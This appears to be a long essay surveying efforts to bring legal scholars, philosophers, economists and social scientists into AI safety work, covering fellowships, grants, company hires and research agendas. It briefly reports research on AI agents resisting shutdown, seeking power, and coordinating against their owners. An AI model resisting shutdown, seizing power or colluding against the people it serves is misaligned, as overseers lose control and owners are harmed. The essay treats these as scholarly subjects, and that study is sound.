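The award depends on a probability nobody knows. If the catastrophe happened once in 10,000 accidents instead of once in 1,000, the right addition would be about $90 million. A jury would have to choose between these figures after hearing experts disagree about them. The method also works only if minor accidents come first and resemble the major one closely enough for a court to see the connection. If a system behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, a court would have had no earlier case in which to award the money, although the prospect of such awards might still have made the company more careful.

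PIBBSS described Weil as moving into alignment, but his proposal belongs to governance because it changes companies' incentives without specifying how an AI system should act. He uses an economic theory of tort law's purpose to argue for changing that law. This is more theoretical than advising clients, but more practical than the work of a legal theorist like Hart, who asked what law is.

He has continued to work on the subject. LawAI published his essay on the limits of liability in August 2024. *2026 Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (Sag, 2026) lists him among the participants at an annual meeting at Emory University, where one topic was strict liability for the most advanced AI systems. He became an AI safety researcher without giving up legal scholarship, but nobody can tell from one case whether he would have done so without the fellowship.

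### Professors recruiting professors

In August 2023, while Weil was at PIBBSS, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The following March, eight law professors who wanted colleagues to join them set out the resulting agenda in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues 2024). They told lawyers that the alignment problem was already familiar to them, because it was another version of the principal-agent problem. They also reassured readers that they did not need a background in mathematics or engineering. Interested scholars could present drafts at a new Center for Law & AI Risk, and the Center for AI Safety was willing to help with computing power.

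The agenda contains 64 questions, most of them grouped by legal specialism. A tax lawyer, for example, can turn to the tax questions and find one about whether tax incentives could encourage safety research. Nearly all the questions concern how to regulate AI or who should pay when it causes harm. Only a few are about how a system itself should act, such as how a weapon could take account of the laws of war, or what alignment researchers can learn from the study of incomplete contracts. Political economy has its own heading, with four questions. There is no heading for legal theory, although people with expertise in jurisprudence attended the workshop.

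Three of the professors, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Kevin Frazier, also tried to make the subject more prestigious. They wanted a top law review to hold a symposium on AI safety, which would have given contributors a publication that any hiring committee recognises. In their proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable funding, titled *funding a consortium of legal scholars and academics doing ai safety*, they requested money for flights and hotels. They thought the main risk was that no leading review would be interested. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, supported the grant, but Manifund had no money left for it after many other year-end grants. The plan failed for lack of travel money before they could find out whether editors would agree.

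At smaller meetings, scholars can get some of the criticism that a supervisor would otherwise give them. Arbel leads the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*, an initiative focused on AI safety, and the university has hosted a roundtable on the subject. Boeglin thanks its participants for comments on his article about aligning AI to the law. He also presented the article at a conference for junior scholars at Northeastern University and at a workshop for fellows at the University of Pennsylvania, where he held the kind of law school fellowship that LawAI now hopes to match. His example shows that a young legal scholar who gets an ordinary academic post can already use it to write about alignment.

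Much of this activity depends on the same few people. Salib is a professor at the University of Houston, helps direct the Center for Law & AI Risk, advises the Center for AI Safety and has visiting positions at LawAI and the research organisation Forethought, according to Forethought's *Peter Salib*. He and Arbel also speak to students. At a lunch announced in Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), they introduced catastrophic risks from AI to a non-technical audience and set aside time for career questions. Such talks could produce legal theorists in perhaps ten years, if some of those students become academics and choose theory.

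Practising lawyers have been easier to attract to short events. The AI Safety Law-a-thon, held in London and online on 25 and 26 October 2025, set out to pair each lawyer with a technical safety researcher. Each pair would prepare a case against a major AI company, working out whether a harm began in the company's underlying model or in a product another firm had built on it. The organisers had expected mostly law students, but more than 45 lawyers signed up within about two days of the announcement, including a partner at a multinational firm, an airline's lead counsel and a caseworker at a regulator. The organisers still needed at least 40 technical researchers.

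## Outreach to economists, political theorists and sociologists

LawAI has recruited from a single discipline, law, since 2020, originally under another name. Programmes for economists, political theorists and sociologists mostly started later, and few have published application numbers. The closest equivalent to LawAI for these disciplines is a residency at the Center for AI Safety, which the centre first offered to philosophers.

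### What the philosophers produced

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety hosted doctoral students, postdocs and professors of philosophy. It wanted them to find muddled concepts in AI safety research, analyse them with philosophers' methods and publish the results. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers, of whom nine were philosophers or ethicists and four were AI researchers. Fellows could get criticism from people who knew decision theory as well as from people who knew machine learning, whereas most of PIBBSS's mentors could offer criticism only from the machine learning side.

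Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, prizes for safety competitions, and a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). If the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, its 25 or so papers would have cost about $57,000 each.

The centre's news list for February to October 2023 includes nine draft papers and four journal articles, with eight philosophers as the main authors. The subjects were close to the core of alignment. Elliott Thornley proved theorems about why it is hard to design a useful agent that will let people switch it off. Simon Goldstein worked on AI systems whose final goal is to be shut down, which are meant to switch themselves off before trying to seize power. When he put this idea to readers of LessWrong, a commenter told him that others had already proposed it. Goldstein asked who, and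 the commenter replied that the idea wasn't useful enough to keep track of.

Some of the fellows have kept working on the subject. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Kirk-Giannini wrote a newspaper article together during the fellowship, and two years later they published their broad definition of AI safety in *Philosophical Studies*. Goldstein went on to write about human survival with the philosophers Cappelen and Hawthorne. The three discuss whether a powerful AI system would want to destroy humanity, and point out that states seek power without wiping out every competitor. They cite J. Dmitri Gallow's paper on instrumental convergence, a fellowship draft that criticised some of the field's own assumptions. Gallow found that some of the standard arguments that AI systems would seek power may fail in traditional decision theory, at least for someone who knows nothing about the systems' goals.

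This is a better record than most field-building programmes can show, and readers can check much of it because the papers are public. The special issue does not show that philosophers unconnected to the programme had come to value the subject, because Kirk-Giannini edited it with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre. The articles in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and *Inquiry* are better evidence of that.

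The centre has not said how many philosophers applied, or what the fellows would have written without the residency. Philosophers were already the easiest outsiders to recruit. A residency that works for them might help institutional economists much less, who have fewer colleagues in the field and fewer papers to respond to.

### The same model for economists

The Center for AI Safety's 2026 fellowship was for scholars of economics, law and international relations. It also accepted applicants from adjacent disciplines, and the examples it gave were political philosophy and security studies, but not sociology. Professors could apply, as could anyone who had or was working towards a doctorate or an American law degree.

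Fellows chose their own research questions and did not need experience in AI research. But applicants had to submit a research proposal, and the Center for AI Safety preferred people who had already thought about how advanced AI affects their discipline. An economic historian who had never considered this could apply, but would have had to work out a question first. The fellowship was mainly for people who had heard of the problem but had not yet had time to work on it.

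Of the eight academics on the list of guest speakers, three were professors of law and two of economics. The others worked in political science, international affairs, and AI alignment and governance. This is about as good a panel of critics as AI safety can offer an economist or a lawyer, but it included no sociologists.

The subject also changed, from largely how AI systems might behave, which the philosophers had studied, to mostly AI governance. The centre invited the 2026 fellows to study how advanced AI could reshape economies, legal systems and relations between states, and which institutions would help. Fellows could choose their own projects, so an economist could presumably have proposed one on incomplete contracts and AI agents, but nothing in the call would have suggested it to her.

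The fellowship ended on 21 August 2026, and by early December no list of its fellows or their papers seems to have appeared. It is too early to hold this against the programme, because the philosophers' news list covers about eight months, the 2026 fellows had less than three, and economists are slow to publish. But the main evidence that the model works for social scientists is still the centre's account of how it worked for philosophers.

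### Economists inside the AI companies

AI companies can offer economists much more than a summer's work. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google hired Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, while Anthropic hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities, which removes much of the career risk because a professor who dislikes the work can go back to her old job. The companies also have data and computing power that no economics department can match, and some of them may offer stock options.

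OpenAI has employed economists for longer, but this has gone less well. Its economic researchers used to belong to the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. When OpenAI broke up that team in October 2024, the economists moved to the chief economist's office (Fortune, 2024). The move took them further from the company's safety work, at least on paper.

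Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". According to Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous people familiar with the matter thought OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. By July 2026 Cunningham was still working in AI safety, at METR.

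Google DeepMind came closest to asking for the people PIBBSS had missed when it advertised for a chief AGI economist in January 2026. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* reports that the company wanted expertise in institutional economics, among other fields, and that the job would cover the distribution of power as well as resources. The economist would also build agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple actors respond to one another. Analytical sociologists routinely use such models, but the company expected a doctorate in economics or equivalent experience.

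Imas is now director of AGI economics there. His group's first paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026, in *The Economics of Intelligence*) takes up a classic question of institutional economics. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, and that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

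This limits a firm's size. Suppose each AI agent brings in $10 a day more than it costs, but misunderstandings between each pair of agents waste 10 cents a day. The fiftieth agent forms 49 new pairs, which waste $4.90, so adding it still earns the firm $5.10 a day. The 101st forms 100 new pairs, which waste $10, so adding it earns nothing. If the agents get better at working together and each pair wastes only 1 cent a day, the firm can grow to about 1,000 agents before adding another earns nothing.

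Imas argues that AI could let firms grow beyond this limit, and that most tests miss the change because they measure what a single agent can do. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. His argument is mainly about economics, but it also bears on safety, since agents that coordinate well enough to run a huge firm could also coordinate against its owners.

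Another of the company's papers, *Economic Policy for AGI*, is further from alignment. It assesses 24 policies on work, welfare and tax for a future in which AI displaces human labour, and recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold. The assessment used an automated system of several AI agents. A political economist might have wanted to add which policies a government would pass and who would block the others.

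### What the Anthropic Institute studies

In March 2026, Anthropic put most of its work on AI's effects on society into a single body, the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that it started with around 30 people. The institute combined three existing teams, one of which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, so most of its staff were not new recruits.

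Anthropic announced three founding hires. Korinek would study how transformative AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, would connect the economists' work to the training of Anthropic's models. Matt Botvinick would lead research on AI and the rule of law.

The rule of law is a central subject of legal and political theory, but Anthropic gave the job to Botvinick, a former professor of neural computation who had been a senior research director at Google DeepMind and then a resident fellow at Yale Law School. He may do it very well, but theorists have rarely moved from their subject into AI. His knowledge of AI was probably worth more to the company than a doctorate in jurisprudence.

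Only part of the institute does AI safety research. In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda with 35 topics in four areas.

| Area | Topics | One of the questions, paraphrased | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | 12 | When do agents that negotiate for people make markets work better? | Understanding AI's effects |
| Threats and resilience | 6 | What kind of hotline would governments and companies need in an AI crisis? | Preventing serious harm |
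| AI systems in the wild | 11 | Which existing laws could apply to agents that run without human oversight? | Both |
| AI-driven research and development | 6 | Who should be able to slow down AI that is rapidly improving itself? | Both |

By a rough count, 15 of the 35 topics are about preventing serious harm from AI: the six on threats, five on understanding and governing AI models, and four on AI that speeds up AI research. Most of the rest concern jobs, growth and the way people think. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broader definition, a study of how to protect workers from mass unemployment would also count as safety research, but a study that only measures which firms have adopted AI would not count under either definition.

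The agenda contains plenty for theorists. Anthropic wants to know what norms emerge when AI agents deal with one another, which is a question for analytical sociologists and institutional economists. It suggests that the law on abandoned ships might help with unsupervised agents. It also asks who may slow down a runaway technology. This is a question of political theory, but Anthropic presents it as a practical matter and offers governments and companies as the possible answers. A political theorist would want to add legislatures, courts and the public, and to ask what entitles any of them to decide.

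Hitzig's job is the clearest link to alignment, because a finding that affects how a company trains its models can change how those models act. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, has described a similar ambition. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that his team wants to find out whether the company can direct its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Few economists outside an AI company could try this, and McCrory said he didn't know if it was possible.

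### What a company's economist can say

Such access may reduce scholars' independence. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation on AI and work, told Tiku that she expected the new hires to push for more public data. But she said the public would lose something if they could no longer speak freely, because so few trusted experts know the subject well. Brad Carson said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. His account is second-hand and he did not name the companies, but he is unlikely to be hostile to the industry, since he chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs.

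Stephen Casper of Harvard said that many of his former colleagues at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this may narrow what they study and recommend. If he is right, an AI company that hires a few economists could influence hundreds who stay in universities.

Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, has said that the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Anthropic also promised candour when it launched the institute. LawAI went further by including in its fellows' terms the right to publish without approval. An economist weighing an offer from any AI company could reasonably ask for the same right.

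Data from inside a company can also be less useful than it seems. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, pushed the company to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. She told Tiku that policymakers later wanted to know whether workers would lose their jobs, and that they could not learn this from usage data. Researchers can't tell from a worker's chatbot conversations whether her employer is about to buy an agent that does her work.

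Companies have also recruited senior people for posts outside research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the legal scholar who helped lead OpenAI's workshop with social scientists at Stanford in 2019, is to be Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is little reason to think the workshop led to his appointment, and a move like his contributes little to alignment research because the post is in public affairs.

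The effect on recruitment depends mainly on whether the economists return to their universities when their leave ends. If they do, they could supervise doctoral students who want to work on transformative AI, and economics departments lack such supervisors. If they stay at the companies, universities will have lost some of the few economists who could have trained others. None of the three had been in post for a year by December 2026.

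### Grants for experiments

Anthropic also pays economists who stay in their universities. It began with grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for research that economists with strong quantitative skills could finish within six months. The money could pay for data or research assistants, and doctoral students were welcome to apply.

The company has since dropped them, after finding that it could not manage many small grants at once. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to research on policies that might prepare society for AI's economic effects. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, which would pay for about seven to 40 projects. The fund won't directly support projects under $1 million, or anyone who applies without an institution.

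It prefers large randomised trials and ambitious pilots, such as guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed or accounts that give workers a share in AI's profits. Few universities have ever attempted experimental social science on this scale. A historian of property rights who needs a year's salary and a good library needs too little money to fit these preferences. Like OpenAI's 2019 call for social scientists, it makes social scientists a generous offer, but the offer is to run experiments.

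Fellowships at the companies have the same tendency. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists social science among the eligible backgrounds for a programme that began in September 2026. But OpenAI prefers empirical and technically strong work, and expects each fellow to produce something like a paper, a benchmark or a dataset, of which political theorists normally produce only papers.

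Anthropic has added an economics and policy track to its four-month fellowship. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* repeats the company's figure that more than 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work. That rate is impressive, but it is self-reported and describes mostly technical cohorts. For its economics fellows, Anthropic wants people who can take direction and contribute to the team's priorities, not people with their own research agenda. This suits a graduate student much better than an established theorist, who has usually spent a decade developing such an agenda. A student might also learn more there than at the Center for AI Safety, where she would have to find her own question.

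### Open problems and game theory

Governments and charities have funded work that is closer to theory. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from several funders, and included economic theory and game theory in its research agenda. A contract theorist could apply for funding to model how a principal can control a cleverer agent. The agenda draws on the mathematical side of institutional economics, and has less to offer someone who, like North, works from the history of merchants and parliaments.

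The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellows work mostly with the tools of computer science. The foundation attracts many applicants, and its figures imply about 178 applications in 2025 and an acceptance rate of 6 percent in 2026. It has not broken the applicants down by discipline, so it is impossible to tell whether economists did not apply or were not accepted.

A few training programmes now treat economics as part of AI safety. AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* describes a nine-week programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 30 fellows could choose the economics of transformative AI alongside alignment and governance. The number who chose economics is not public. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni, who took a first degree in economics and worked at the US Federal Reserve. Her project was on how misalignment compounds when several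 AI systems interact, a problem familiar to people who study institutions. But she had already retrained, as Gates expected social scientists would have to, by taking a master's degree in computer science and joining a computer science laboratory at MIT.

The economics of AI is growing quickly outside the safety field. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab researches transformative AI, and its best-known recent work is about young workers' jobs. Microsoft has made economics professors fellows of its AI Economy Institute, and one of them is modelling how shortages of computing power and energy determine which firms adopt AI. Economists can join either programme without a view on whether people might lose control of AI systems. These programmes may eventually supply recruits to AI safety, or they may satisfy economists who would otherwise have tried to join the field.

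By contrast, *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians a set of open problems, with more in an online repository, and urges each reader to pick one "whose language already feels like home" and begin with the simplest interesting case. A companion project collects machine-checked proofs and records whether submitted solutions are correct. A mathematician can therefore contribute, and find out whether she has succeeded, without applying for anything or knowing anyone in the field.

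Economists have nothing quite like this. The law professors' 2024 agenda touches on political economy, and Anthropic's 35 topics are open to anyone, but both list large subjects. Few of the questions are small enough for a newcomer to finish in a month, and nobody has committed to checking the answers. A computer can seldom verify answers in social science theory, although models of agents and contracts come fairly close to being checkable in this way.

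### Very little for political theorists and sociologists

Nobody in AI safety seems to have run a fellowship, grant round or workshop specifically for political theorists or analytical sociologists, so there are almost no applications to count and no group of former fellows to follow. Both groups can apply to broader programmes, and PIBBSS asked for political theorists in two of its calls for 2026.

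Political theorists have better prospects because they can sometimes enter as philosophers. The Future Impact Group has offered part-time fellowships in philosophy for safe AI, which took five to ten hours a week and were open to postgraduates from several disciplines as well as to specialists in decision theory and game theory. A doctoral student could try the field this way without putting her dissertation aside. However, the group emphasized philosophical questions that could improve technical safety, and someone who studies parliaments might not have thought the fellowship was meant for her.

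Sociologists who study AI more often find colleagues outside AI safety. Loyola University Chicago's *Introducing our Critical AI Policy Virtual Fellows 2026!* presents the first cohort of its online programme with Manchester Metropolitan University. The fellows come from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and bring what the university calls critical perspectives to work on digital policy. The programme has no evident connection to AI safety, but it suggests that a small university centre can assemble an international group of critical scholars without bringing them to San Francisco or paying them professors' salaries.

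A list of open problems might be the easiest thing to try with analytical sociologists, because they already build models with simple cases. One problem could start from the wholesalers whose purchasing agents break promises to suppliers. Suppose 100 agents each begin to break promises once they have seen enough others do it. If they all run on the same AI model and each needs to see five others, four promise-breakers change nothing, but a fifth sets off the remaining 95. If the agents run on different models with different thresholds, the outcome depends on how those thresholds are spread, as it did with the striking clerks. A sociologist could use methods she already teaches to study how many different models a market needs before such a collapse becomes unlikely.
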